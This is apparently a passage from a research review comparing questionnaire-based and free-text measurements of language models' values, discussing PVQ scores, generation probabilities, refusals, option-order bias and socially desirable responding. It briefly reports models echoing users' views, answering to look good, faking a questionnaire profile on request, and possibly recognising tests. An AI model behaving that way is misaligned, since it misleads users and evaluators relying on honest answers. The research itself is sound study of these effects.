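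People who write as themselves are also hard to judge. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that other people's labels of the emotions in a text often failed to match the writers' own. Values can be even harder to detect, because a text may never mention them. One participant in the month-long chat study by Yun and colleagues rated the security of society 5 out of 6, while the language model that had read their chats guessed 2. The participant called this an inference from silence. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 75% thought the one from the questionnaire represented them better than the one from their chats.

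Readers' own values also affect which values they see in a text. *Whose Values?* found that for 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and both forms of security, how strongly raters held a value predicted how readily they saw it in other people's posts. A larger and more varied group of readers reduces this effect, but their ratings still measure how the text comes across.

Researchers can compare the labels on human writing with what the writers report about themselves. With a language model, they can test whether it chooses its own earlier answer over another one. Chetvergov and colleagues later showed each configuration its own free answer next to a ready-made response. All 17 configurations with enough usable data preferred their own, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always the other response) to 1 (always its own). This suggests that the answers were not arbitrary,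 although a model might also prefer its own wording.

The preference does not show which value lies behind the answer. In one situation, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and finding support. In pairwise comparisons, it chose a different response all eight times that response appeared. Its free-text answer recommended seeing a divorce attorney, making a plan and regaining control. Readers could label all three texts correctly and still not know which of them, if any, reflects a lasting priority of the model.

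## Whether free-text scores agree with the Portrait Values Questionnaire

A scorer that matches human readers may still measure a model's priorities poorly. Comparing its scores with the same model's answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire is one way to check. The few studies that have done this found little agreement. The cause could be a flaw in the questionnaire or the text scores, or a real difference between how a model rates itself and how it answers users.

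### Comparing two profiles

The usual way to test agreement is to rank the ten values under each measure and compute Spearman's rho. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) reports a PVQ-40 profile and a generation profile for each of eight open models, including Qwen2.5-72B. The PVQ-40 score is the mean rating on a scale of 1 to 6. The generation score reflects how likely the model is to write responses associated with the value, with scores closer to zero indicating a higher likelihood.

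| Value | PVQ-40 score | Rank | Generation score | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5.75 | 1 | −178.1 | 3 | 4 |
| Universalism | 5.67 | 2 | −170.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 5.62 | 3 | −161.8 | 1 | 4 |
| Hedonism | 4.00 | 4.5 | −205.0 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Security | 4.00 | 4.5 | −186.7 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Conformity | 3.62 | 6 | −184.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Stimulation | 3.33 | 7 | −188.2 | 6 | 1 |
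| Tradition | 3.12 | 8 | −193.2 | 7 | 1 |
| Achievement | 2.75 | 9 | −196.0 | 8 | 1 |
| Power | 1.50 | 10 | −198.2 | 9 | 1 |

Hedonism and security tie on the PVQ-40, so each gets the average of ranks 4 and 5. The squared differences add up to 46.5:

rho = 1 − 6 × 46.5 / (10 × 99) = 0.72

Hedonism accounts for about two-thirds of the disagreement. Without it, the other nine values have a rho of 0.92.

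With ten values, rho must be above about 0.65 or below about -0.65 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, a single comparison would reach that threshold less than a third of the time. A low rho for one model is therefore weak evidence that the two measures disagree, and researchers need to test many models.

A high rho between text scores and questionnaire scores can also mislead, because models tend to have similar value profiles, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. One model's text scores may therefore correlate with another model's questionnaire scores. To show that a method captures something about a particular model, researchers need to find that the model's text scores match its own questionnaire scores better than they match those of other models.

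### Value Portrait and its tags

The responses behind the generation scores come from *Value Portrait*, a dataset Han and colleagues built to avoid relying on readers' impressions of which values a text contains. GPT-4o wrote five responses to each of the 104 queries, giving 520 query-response pairs. An average of 46 people rated each pair on the PVQ's six-point scale, answering "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?" All 681 participants also filled in the PVQ-21.

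The researchers then correlated the ratings of each response with the raters' scores on each value. A response counted as an item for a value if the correlation was above 0.3 or below -0.3, with a p-value below 0.05. For example, a response could count as a tradition item if people who care more about tradition found it closer to their own thoughts than other people did.

These tags record who agrees with a response, which can differ from what the response is about. For example, most readers would say that a response recommending six months of savings for living costs expresses security. But if nearly everyone agrees with it, agreement can't correlate with how much people value security, and the response gets no tag. To see how far the two kinds of label diverge, Han and colleagues had people rate texts from ValueNet and Value FULCRA in the same way. Only 5% of the ValueNet texts and 10%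 of the FULCRA texts aligned with their original labels. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the annotators' biases and stereotypes. Another explanation is that the annotators correctly described texts that people of all kinds agree with.

Some of the tags are probably due to chance. With 46 raters, a response unrelated to a value will show a correlation beyond 0.3 about 4% of the time. There are 5,200 combinations of response and value, so chance could produce about 220 tags. The dataset has 549, so by this estimate up to 40% of them could be false.

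### Generation probabilities in eight open models

Song and colleagues, who belong to the same research group, used these responses to compare self-reports with what models tend to write. They didn't ask the models to rate the responses. Instead, they measured how probable each response was as an answer to its query. A model assigns a probability to every token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

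log P(response) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + …

A value's generation score is the average of this sum over all responses tagged with that value. A model inclined towards benevolence should assign higher probabilities to responses that benevolent people agree with.

The researchers tested a smaller and a larger version of each of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. They also gave each model the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21, with the answer options in both orders.

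| Profiles compared | Average rho | Range over eight models | Models above 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | 0.74 | 0.42 to 0.94 | 6 |
| Generation scores and PVQ-40 | 0.31 | −0.08 to 0.72 | 1 |
| Generation scores and PVQ-21 | 0.28 | −0.11 to 0.64 | 0 |

In all eight models, the two questionnaires agreed more with each other than with the generation scores. If the direction of the gap were a coin toss for each model, this result would occur one time in 256.

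If a model has stable priorities, items for the same value should get similar scores. The researchers measured this with eta-squared, the share of the variation in item scores that grouping by value accounts for. A random grouping of the PVQ-40's 40 items into ten values would give about 0.23, and the models averaged 0.53. For the generation scores, a random grouping would give 0.04, and the models also averaged 0.04, so responses with the same value tag differed from each other about as much as responses with different tags.

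Song and colleagues explain the contrast by item transparency, meaning how easily a respondent can tell what an item measures. They showed seven of the models each item alongside the definition of each value and asked whether the item measured that value. The average F1 was 0.68 for the PVQ-40 and 0.71 for the PVQ-21, but only about 0.10 for the *Value Portrait* scenarios and responses. In a separate test, they compared embeddings of the items with embeddings of the definitions. The nearest definition was the right one for 78% of the PVQ-40 items and 11% of the *Value Portrait* items, compared with 10% for guessing.

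A model that recognises a portrait as being about power may rate it low because wanting power looks bad. It will probably rate the other power portraits low too, so its ratings will be consistent even if it has no underlying priority. Song and colleagues conclude that questionnaire profiles largely reflect how models react to the wording of the items, and that generation scores are more reliable.

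The recognition test does not fully support this, because F1 would also be close to 0.10 if many of the tags were accidental or had little to do with the content of the responses. The two prompts also differed. For PVQ items, the question was whether the item measures a value. For *Value Portrait* items, it was whether the item "primarily" measures the value, which encourages a "no" for every secondary value.

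### Problems with the generation scores

The models only assign probabilities to responses that GPT-4o wrote, so the design does not test free text. Song and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they checked whether the responses resemble what the models would write. For each scenario, they sampled ten answers from the model and ranked them by probability together with the five GPT-4o responses. The highest-ranked GPT-4o response had a median rank of fourth out of 15, but this varied widely between models. For both Gemma models the median rank was 11, so in a typical scenario every answer the model had written was more probable than any of the GPT-4o responses. For Qwen2.5-72B, whose scores appear in the table above, it was 10.

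Response length is a bigger problem. The published scores are sums of token log-probabilities, uncorrected for length, so every extra token lowers them. If a model's tokens have an average log-probability of −1.5, a response of 108 tokens scores −162 and one of 137 tokens scores about −206. These are almost exactly Qwen2.5-72B's scores for benevolence and hedonism. Hedonism could therefore come last only because the responses tagged with it are about a quarter longer. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens would largely remove this effect, but Song and colleagues do not report scores per token. Differences in length also add variation unrelated to values, which pushes eta-squared towards the random level.

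A length effect would move a value in the same direction in every model, because all the models score the same responses. In the scores published by Song and colleagues, hedonism ranks lower in the generation profile than on the PVQ-40 in all eight models, and power ranks higher in all eight. This contradicts their statement that no value consistently rises or falls across the eight models. The rise of power is less informative, because seven of the models ranked it last on the questionnaire, so it could not rank lower in the generation profile. The rise could also mean that models understate power when they rate themselves.

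Ignoring the sign of the correlations may also distort the scores. Song and colleagues' formula includes every response whose absolute correlation with a value exceeds 0.3. If the code follows the formula, a response that tradition-minded people reject counts towards tradition as much as one they like. A model that readily produces responses they reject and avoids ones they like could therefore still get a middling score for tradition.

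The published scores also allow a comparison between models, which shows how little of the agreement is specific to any one of them:

| Profiles compared | Average rho |
|---|---|
| PVQ-40 profiles of two different models | 0.60 |
| Generation profiles of two different models | 0.56 |
| Generation and PVQ-40 profiles of the same model | 0.31 |
| Generation profile of one model and PVQ-40 profile of another | 0.23 |

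A value profile depends more on the measurement method than on the model. A model's free-text scores match its own questionnaire scores only slightly better (0.31) than they match another model's (0.23), and with eight models, that difference could easily be chance. Both figures are recalculated from the rankings.

Different models agree at about 0.60 on the PVQ-40, so much of the 0.74 agreement between the two questionnaires may reflect a profile that all the models share. The PVQ-21 also uses similar portraits and the same six answers, though Song and colleagues don't state how many portraits the two versions have in common. Whatever the number, two versions of one questionnaire should agree more than two unrelated methods, even if both methods are valid.

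An experiment with personas provides the clearest test of whether the generation scores respond to values at all. Song and colleagues told seven of the models to act as a person of a certain sex, age, education or political orientation, and compared the resulting shifts in value scores with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. The PVQ-40 scores shifted in the same direction as the human differences in 62 of 80 cases, the PVQ-21 scores in 55, and the generation scores in 40, the number expected by chance. The questionnaire shifts were also about three times as large as the human differences, relative to the spread of each profile. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that questionnaires exaggerate how well models can imitate a group.

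Their data also point to a fault in the generation scores. A left-wing and a right-wing persona should shift a profile in roughly opposite directions, and on the PVQ-40 they do, with a cosine of −0.84 between the two shifts. In the generation scores, the cosine is +0.92, so both personas shifted the profile in nearly the same direction. The male and female personas did too (0.93). The generation scores seem to respond to the presence of a persona, whatever it is, which makes it hard to treat them as the better measure of a model's values.

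### Free answers compared with the PVQ-40

*STONIC* comes closer to the question, because its models wrote their own answers. Chetvergov and colleagues gave the PVQ-40 to the same configurations that rated responses, chose between them and wrote free answers to the 5,144 situations. They then compared the rankings of the ten values within each configuration:

| Profiles compared | Configurations | Median rho | Range |
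|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and free answers | 14 | 0.037 | −0.18 to 0.46 |
| Ratings of responses and free answers | 18 | 0.436 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| Choices between responses and free answers | 23 | 0.503 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.733 | −0.38 to 0.95 |

Median agreement was 0.037, so the questionnaire gave practically no information about the order of values in the free answers. None of the 14 configurations reached 0.65. In the average PVQ-40 profile, self-direction ranked first, universalism second, benevolence third and conformity ninth. In the average free-answer profile, benevolence, security and conformity ranked highest, and universalism ranked ninth. Power came last in both.

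The averages for the free answers cover more configurations than those for the PVQ-40, so a correlation between them is only a rough illustration. It comes to 0.15:

rho = 1 − 6 × 140 / 990 = 0.15

Universalism accounts for 49 of the 140 in the sum of squared rank differences. These profiles depend on ValueLlama, which was barely better than guessing when Chetvergov and colleagues compared its labels with human ones. Another scorer ranked universalism first in the same answers. If universalism moved from ninth to second, its rank on the PVQ, and the other values kept their order, rho would rise from 0.15 to 0.47. Some of the disagreement with the PVQ may therefore come from ValueLlama failing to detect universalism.

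The correlation of 0.436 between ratings and free answers looks more encouraging, but part of it may come from using ValueLlama for both profiles. Chetvergov and colleagues used it to score the free answers and also to label the values expressed in each ready-made response, which they needed to turn ratings into a value profile. Its systematic errors therefore affect both profiles and could make them look more alike. The PVQ-40 comparison doesn't have this problem, because the questionnaire's scoring key already assigns a value to each portrait.

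The ratings and the free answers also use the same situations. To check whether this matters, Chetvergov and colleagues compared a model's two profiles for the same situation with profiles from randomly paired situations. Matching the situations raised the cosine between ratings and free answers by a median of 0.07, compared with 0.67 for ratings and choices. A model's ratings in a situation only weakly predicted the values in its free answer, at least as ValueLlama scored them.

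Self-reports did predict another kind of behaviour, the model's choices between concrete responses to a situation. In the median of the 17 configurations with usable data, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Ten of the 17 met all the researchers' criteria for a reliable effect. The PVQ's portraits are more general, so they are less directly related to such choices.

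### Models that know the questionnaire

The PVQ is freely available online, and a model that learned it in training might give answers that reflect this knowledge. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the PVQ-40 and three other questionnaires that measure personality, moral foundations and "dark" traits such as narcissism. They set the models several tasks:

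| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an item from its number (similarity to the real text) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a plain definition of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 39% | 79% | no clear baseline |
| Match an item to the trait it measures (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.10 for guessing on the PVQ-40 |
| Answer so as to reach a given score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 to 2.17 for guessing |

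The scores for the 21 models and for GPT-5 are averages over the four questionnaires. The researchers report stronger contamination for the PVQ-40 and the personality inventory than for the other two.

Only some of these tasks require memory of the questionnaire. An average similarity of 0.31 is no higher than a model could get by knowing only what the trait means, so most of the models could not recite the items, though GPT-5 could to some extent. Filling in a missing keyword is weaker evidence of memory, because a reader can guess many of the words from the rest of the sentence. Matching items to traits requires no memory, because psychologists write the items to be clear, and a careful reader with the list of values could match them without having seen the questionnaire.

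The contamination study's F1 of 0.94 is much higher than the 0.68 that Song and colleagues found for the PVQ-40. The two studies used different models and asked different questions. The contamination study had models pick from a list of all the traits, whereas Song and colleagues had them answer yes or no for each value, so a model could say yes to several values for one item.

The last task shows that models could fake a profile to match a target, but not that they do so without being asked, or which profile they would produce. The researchers didn't test whether contamination changes a model's scores and left this for future work. For now, a strong model's PVQ answers could reflect its priorities, a description of the "right" answers that it learned in training, or both, and the questionnaire alone can't distinguish between these.

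### What happens with people

Researchers have better reason to trust the questionnaire for people than for language models, because decades of studies have tested it on human respondents. Comparing people's questionnaire scores with scores from their own writing gives a sense of how much agreement to expect.

In the month-long chat study by Yun and colleagues, a language model's predictions of people's values agreed moderately with their own PVQ-RR answers, but the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. It had plenty of text, since the 20 participants averaged about 159 exchanges and 110 topics each.

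The subject matter of everyday chat is a likely reason for both errors. It is full of decisions about work, plans and free time, which can look like self-direction. Someone can also follow their family's customs for years without mentioning them to a chatbot.

Thirteen of the 20 participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. A profile inferred from text can evidently persuade people even when it differs from their own ratings in a consistent direction.

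Simpler scorers do worse. Counts from the Personal Values Dictionary correlated with people's questionnaire scores at 0.31 at best, and at about zero for power and security. Even when writers have stable values and answer the questionnaire sincerely, moderate agreement seems to be roughly the most that current methods can get from free text, so researchers should not expect a correlation of 0.9 for language models.

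### Three ways to read the disagreement

The questionnaire may be wrong about models. Models can identify what the portraits measure, the strongest ones have partly memorised them, and nearly all rate power low and benevolence high, as a respondent trying to look good would. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't prove that the questionnaire is wrong. People can also tell that a portrait about being rich is about wealth, and the PVQ still works for them. The questionnaire also distinguished a left-wing persona from a right-wing one when the generation scores did not. This may only show that models know political stereotypes, but a measure that could not detect even that difference would be worse.

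The disagreement may instead come from errors in the text scores, and both main studies strongly support this explanation. The generation scores depend on length and on doubtful tags, and *STONIC*'s free-answer profiles depend on ValueLlama. In each study, much of the disagreement comes from one value that the method may have misjudged (hedonism for Qwen2.5-72B, universalism in *STONIC*).

Random noise in the scores is a less likely explanation. Noise weakens a correlation by a known amount:

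observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

Suppose the true correlation between PVQ and free-text profiles is 0.8, and the PVQ's reliability is 0.74, the agreement between its two versions. Noise alone would reduce the correlation to 0.037 only if the free-text scores had a reliability of about 0.003. ValueLlama's scores are much more repeatable than that. In the follow-up study of GPV, a model's profiles from two different sets of prompts correlated at 0.87 on average. A true correlation of 0.8 would therefore require systematic errors, such as missing one value in nearly every answer.

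The remaining possibility is that the two methods measure different things. The PVQ asks respondents how much a person described in general terms resembles them. A free-text answer addresses a particular user's problem, so it reflects that user's needs and the norms of giving advice as well as any priorities of the model. A good answer to someone who fears a violent partner will stress safety, whether or not the model would rate safety as its own highest priority. This would explain why security ranked higher in *STONIC*'s free answers than on the PVQ-40. Security was also among the top values, along with benevolence and self-direction, in the *Value Portrait* benchmark, where Han and colleagues had 44 models rate responses to real queries.

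This reading must be at least partly right, because the leading value in free answers changed from benevolence to security to conformity as Chetvergov and colleagues moved between sets of prompts, and a single PVQ profile can't match all three. But the size of the difference is still unknown, because no published comparison applies both the questionnaire and a scorer that has done well against human labels to the same models. The FULCRA model, which did best in Chetvergov and colleagues' check, would be an obvious candidate for the scorer. Until someone runs that comparison, a low correlation is weak evidence both that the PVQ is invalid and that free text shows a model's "real" values.

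Researchers could test the three readings because each implies different results. Models would answer the PVQ, write free answers to situations that bring up all ten values about equally often, and make choices in a separate set of situations. Two scorers that agree with human readers would score the written answers.

- If the scorer is the problem, the correlation with the PVQ should rise when a better scorer replaces ValueLlama.
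- If the questionnaire is the problem, the two scorers should agree with each other and predict the choices, while the PVQ should not.
- If the methods measure different things, each should be stable when repeated, and each should predict different behaviour. For example, the PVQ might predict how a model describes itself, and the free-text scores what it recommends to users.

Each test should also compare a model's text scores with other models' questionnaires, to check that any agreement is specific to the model.

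The models also need to be more varied. Song and colleagues could only use open models because their method requires token probabilities, and Chetvergov and colleagues' panel is also open-weight. The strongest closed models may behave differently. In the contamination study, GPT-5 showed much more knowledge of the questionnaires than most of the other models. Scoring free text requires only the models' answers, so researchers could also run this comparison on closed models.

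## Refusals, agreement bias and format effects in free-text scores

When a model writes freely, it has no rating to refuse, no statement to agree with and no list of options to choose from, which removes some of the problems with questionnaires. But refusals, agreement bias and format effects can each return later, in the text itself or in the way a scorer handles it.

### Refusals and missing ratings

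*STONIC* shows how much questionnaire-style data can go missing. Chetvergov and colleagues accepted a rating only if the model returned exactly one of six phrases. In 14 of their 35 configurations, almost no ratings met this rule, and only 14 others reached 80% coverage. When the same models answered freely, 34 of the 35 configurations returned text for at least 96% of the situations. Phi-3 Medium, for example, gave no usable ratings or choices but answered every situation in its own words.

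Thirteen of the 14 configurations without usable ratings were base models, which often ignore format instructions, so most of these failures probably have little to do with reluctance. Free text solves the format problem well, although ValueLlama still found no value in almost half of the answers.

Models also tend to decline questions selectively. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) put European survey questions to several models without prescribing the form of the answer. To compare all the models, it had to drop eight questions that at least one model would not answer. Four of these were also among the questions that people most often left blank. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of the 2024 American election, Claude 3 Haiku declined to estimate Kamala Harris's favourability but gave figures for Donald Trump.

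Refusal rates also depend on how the user raises a topic. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) covers 38 topics, each discussed by three simulated users. When the users asked directly for an opinion, Llama 4 Maverick refused most often, in 29.8% of conversations, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 8.8%. When the users argued for a position instead, no model refused in more than 1% of conversations. Llama 4 Maverick refused all three users on only three topics (7.9%), so counting a topic as refused only when the model refuses every user would miss most of its refusals.

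### Sorting the answers that take no position

Many answers fall between a refusal and an opinion. Suppose a user asks whether to move an ageing father into a care home. A researcher could sort the replies like this:

| Kind of answer | Invented example | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't advise on decisions about your family." | no score; lowers coverage |
| Disclaimer, then advice | "As an AI I have no parents, but I'd keep him at home for now." | score the advice only |
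| Both sides, no recommendation | "Home care honours what he did for you. A care home protects your career." | values present, direction unclear |
| Practical advice only | "Visit three homes and compare their waiting lists." | answered, no value found |
| Recommendation with a reason | "Keep him at home, because he looked after you." | presence and direction |

The coding scheme in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) makes some of the same distinctions, with separate labels for declining the question, answering on practical grounds alone and reasoning about values. It also has a label for responses in which the model refuses to reveal its reasoning but still gives a full recommendation. A search for phrases like "I can't share" would wrongly count these responses as refusals.

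Refusals and hedges need separate counts. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified refusals from 16 models and found no hedging among them, so a low refusal rate doesn't show how often a model avoids taking sides. Some refusals are also hard to spot, since between 22% and 34% of the Qwen models' refusals were implicit. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced some alternative content in 67% of its refusals, and a scorer that reads this content will assign values to an answer to a different question.

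Scoring refusal and hedging on a single scale is less informative than scoring them separately. The judge prompt in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) assigns 0 to a complete refusal, 50 to a heavily hedged answer and 100 to a direct one. A model that refuses half the time and answers directly the other half averages 50, the same as a model that always hedges heavily.

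Balanced answers can be common. *GYROval* reports that CDEval, an earlier benchmark, included spot checks of six free answers by GPT-4, five of which favoured neither side. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but a forced choice would have recorded a preference in all six.

These answers can mislead a scorer in two ways. A scorer that looks for a recommendation in the whole text finds none. If it first extracts separate opinions, as GPV does, it may find one for tradition and one for achievement in the care-home answer above. The profile then shows support for both values, although the model recommended neither course.

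A model may respond to questions that assume personal experience or emotions by pointing out that it is an AI. Better prompts prevent some of these responses. Ye and colleagues, for example, told GPT-4o to avoid such questions.

### How dropping refusals biases a profile

Suppose a researcher uses 100 prompts, 60 about everyday matters and 40 about religion and custom. The model answers all 60 everyday prompts and supports tradition in 12 of its answers. It refuses 30 of the 40 prompts about religion and custom and supports tradition in 5 of its 10 answers to the rest.

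| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Calculation | Answers supporting tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as no support | 17/100 | 17% |
| Drop them | 17/70 | 24% |
| Drop them, then restore the original mix of topics | 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% | 32% |

Dropping the refusals makes tradition look less important, because the prompts that remain are mostly about other things. The last row corrects for this, but only if the model would have answered the refused prompts the way it answered others on the same topic. Without that assumption, the figure could lie anywhere from 17% (no support in any refused prompt) to 47% (support in all 30). Reporting this range shows readers whether the refusals could reverse a comparison between two models.

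Keeping only the prompts that every model answered, as in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, makes the comparison between models fairer. But the model that refuses the most prompts then determines which ones remain, and the resulting profile leaves out sensitive topics that even one model refuses to discuss.

### Agreement bias in questionnaires

Centring would have repaired the almost uniformly positive correlations in the questionnaire data of Ye and colleagues if each model had simply added a constant to all its ratings. It also pushes correlations below zero whatever the data look like. If ten centred scores sum to zero and vary equally, their average correlation r must satisfy

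0 = 10 + 10 × 9 × r, so r = −1/9 ≈ −0.11

Centring automatically makes some correlations negative, so the useful test is whether the negative correlations appear between opposing values. In the GPV study, the centred correlations still did not match the value circle. Whatever distorted the ratings may have affected some values more than others, or the models' ratings may have had little structure to recover.

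Neither explanation is quite acquiescence in the usual sense of agreeing with any assertion. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for this effect in people. It also describes an earlier test of language models, covering only 176 questions, in which changes in wording affected the models' answers but not in a consistent direction. The PVQ alone cannot distinguish a respondent who agrees with everything from one who cares about everything, because every portrait counts towards its value. Doing so would require some items that count against a value.

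A question that invites a yes can produce agreement in open answers as well as on a rating scale. ValueBench turned questionnaire items into requests for advice and let the models answer at any length, but the correlations were again almost all positive.

### Echoing the user's values

In ordinary conversation, a model is more likely to agree with the user than with a questionnaire item. The simulated users in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* got almost no refusals when they argued for a position, but the models often came to agree with them. The researchers conclude that the models were engaging with the users' arguments, and that their agreement was not a disguised refusal. Either way, if a user argues for family customs and the model comes to agree, its text will score high on tradition because of what the user said.

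Mirrored prompts can measure this. In one version, the person with the government job wants to open the restaurant and asks what the model thinks. In the other, the same person wants to stay in the job. All the facts are identical. Suppose the answers score +0.8 for self-direction in the first version and 0.0 in the second:

model's own lean = (0.8 + 0.0) / 2 = +0.4

effect of the user's preference = (0.8 − 0.0) / 2 = 0.4

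Here the user's preference shifts the score by as much as the model's own lean. A researcher with only the first version would have reported a self-direction score twice as high. Scoring the prompt for values, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did, is easier. It is a rougher check, though, because it shows which values the user raised but not what the model would have said without them.

### Approving language and social desirability

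Texts about values mostly support them. In the GPV data, 16,116 of the 19,910 scored opinions from language models (81%) supported the value. The same calculation for the 791 human bloggers gives 80%, so the cheerful tone of chatbots probably doesn't explain the high figure. Ye and colleagues point out that values are by definition things people find desirable, so support should be more common than opposition. ValueLlama may also choose the label "support" too often. Either way, a positive score is weak evidence that a model holds a value.

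The totals hide large differences between values, which one can work out from the published counts:

| Value | Opinions in favour, bloggers | Opinions in favour, models |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 88% | 97% |
| Universalism | 84% | 91% |
| Conformity | 27% | 28% |
| Tradition | 65% | 45% |
| Hedonism | 88% | 59% |
| Power | 83% | 36% |
| All ten values | 80% | 81% |

The models were more favourable than people towards the welfare of others and much less favourable towards pleasure and power. We would expect this pattern from social desirability, but not from a habit of approving of everything, which would raise the scores in every row. An advantage of the comparison is that the same extractor and scorer were used on both sets of texts. However, bloggers chose their own subjects, while the models answered questions that put values in conflict, and the figure for power rests on only 201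 opinions. The models may also have been trained to hold these priorities, in which case their answers would be both socially desirable and representative of the models.

The evidence from questionnaires is more direct. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models personas with known personality profiles and had them fill in personality questionnaires. On ordinary rating scales, the models' answers shifted strongly and consistently towards desirable ones. The researchers then built a questionnaire of 30 pairs of statements about different traits, matched so that both statements in a pair looked about equally good. The respondent indicates which statement fits better and by how much. This format greatly reduced the bias and mostly preserved the intended profiles.

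Free-text questions could also offer options matched for desirability. In a dilemma between benevolence and power, benevolence looks better, so a model can choose it without revealing much. A dilemma between helping a friend and treating strangers fairly sets benevolence against universalism, and neither choice looks bad. Ye and colleagues' instructions for writing questions partly address this problem. Instead of asking whether the model likes to help others, they suggest describing a situation in which helping requires a sacrifice. This makes the flattering answer less automatic, but many readers will still admire a model that makes the sacrifice, so matching the options for desirability would be a stricter test.

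Before the study, people could rate how good each course of action looks, to match the options in a dilemma. Researchers could then compare scores from matched and unmatched dilemmas. If a model supports benevolence strongly only when the alternative is unattractive, much of its benevolence score probably reflects desirability. Dilemmas also hide the target value better than the PVQ's portraits do, but a model may still recognise a test and answer accordingly.

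### Option order

Chetvergov and colleagues showed each pair of responses in both orders, so a model that ignores position should pick the response labelled A exactly half the time. All 18 configurations that qualified for the test differed from this by a statistically significant amount, ten favouring A and eight favouring B. The median rate of choosing A was close to half, at 52.2%, but individual rates ranged from 38.6% for Llama 3 8B to 65.7% for Ministral 8B.

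The effect on individual choices is larger than these percentages make it look. A model with a stable preference picks A once and B once when the order changes, which adds nothing to the imbalance. Only pairs in which it picks the same letter both times do:

share of A − 0.5 = (share of pairs with A twice − share with B twice) / 2

For Ministral 8B, the left side is 0.157, so the share of pairs where the model chose A both times must exceed the share where it chose B both times by 31 percentage points. If every pair produced two usable choices, the winner depended on the order in at least 31% of pairs.

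The lean differs in direction between models, so no single correction works for all of them. In the research that *GYROval* reviews, an option's letter often mattered more than its position. On 1,000 questions with balanced answers, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred C. Averaging over the different orders removed the bias, but telling a model that the options were in random order did not. In *STONIC*'s own-answer test, Chetvergov and colleagues scored a comparison as zero if the winner changed with the order and kept it in the average, so unstable choices pull the result towards "no preference".

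Free answers avoid all of this because the prompt contains no options, but the form of the request can still affect the answers.

### Short choices compared with long answers

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether the values behind a model's short choices match the values in its long answers. They used five small models from 2024 or earlier, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen 2 and OLMo), each in a base version and a version trained further to be a helpful assistant.

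For the short answers, each model read the 1,360 situations in DailyDilemmas and returned only "Action 1" or "Action 2". The dataset lists the values behind each action, from a set of 301. For instance, if a model chooses to disclose an illness, honesty and courage win over privacy and independence. TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates players in team games, converted these wins into a score for each value. Every value starts at 25 and rises when its side wins.

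TrueSkill adds up the strengths of a team's members, so it predicts that the side with more values will win. In Nair and Wang's worked example, honesty's score rises from 25 to only 25.013 when its side of five values beats a side of two, then to 29.465 when its side of three beats a side of four. A value's score therefore depends partly on how many other values the dataset lists beside it.

For the long answers, the model had to write exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same situation, in an order that reflected its own value preferences. GPT-4o then separated the arguments and assigned values to each. A value's score depends on how early it first appears:

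position in one answer = number of the first argument with the value / total number of arguments

preference = −(average position over the answers that contain the value)

If loyalty first appears in the second of ten arguments in one answer and in the sixth of ten in another, its average position is 0.4 and its preference is −0.4. Values with preferences closer to zero rank higher. The average leaves out answers that never mention the value, so a value that comes up once, in an opening argument, can outrank one that appears near the top of hundreds of answers.

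The preferences from short choices correlated only weakly with those from long answers, whether the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments. The assistant versions were somewhat more consistent than the base versions. Nair and Wang report similarly weak correlations between any two lengths of long answer, but in their detailed results, answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with answers of five, especially on everyday dilemmas. On 63 OpinionQA questions about public issues such as crime and automation, agreement between lengths was generally lower, and the assistant versions were not reliably more consistent than the base versions.

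Some of the disagreement between short and long answers is noise. The researchers drew ten long answers to the same prompts at a temperature of 0.9, which allows considerable randomness, and compared the resulting rankings. OLMo's rankings agreed poorly with one another, so the weak agreement between its short and long answers is not surprising. Researchers should make this comparison whenever they vary length, because rankings from answers of different lengths cannot be expected to agree more than rankings from answers of the same length.

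Nair and Wang's design has other weaknesses as evidence about free text. The dataset supplied the value labels for the short choices and GPT-4o supplied those for the long answers, so some of the disagreement between short and long responses may come from the difference in labelling. Asking a model to sort arguments by its own preferences is also partly a self-report, and a small model may follow the instruction badly. Many of the 301 values differ only slightly, and grouping them into Schwartz's ten might raise the correlations, but they did not test this. Their results still give good reason to doubt that a profile measured at one length will hold at another, particularly for small models.

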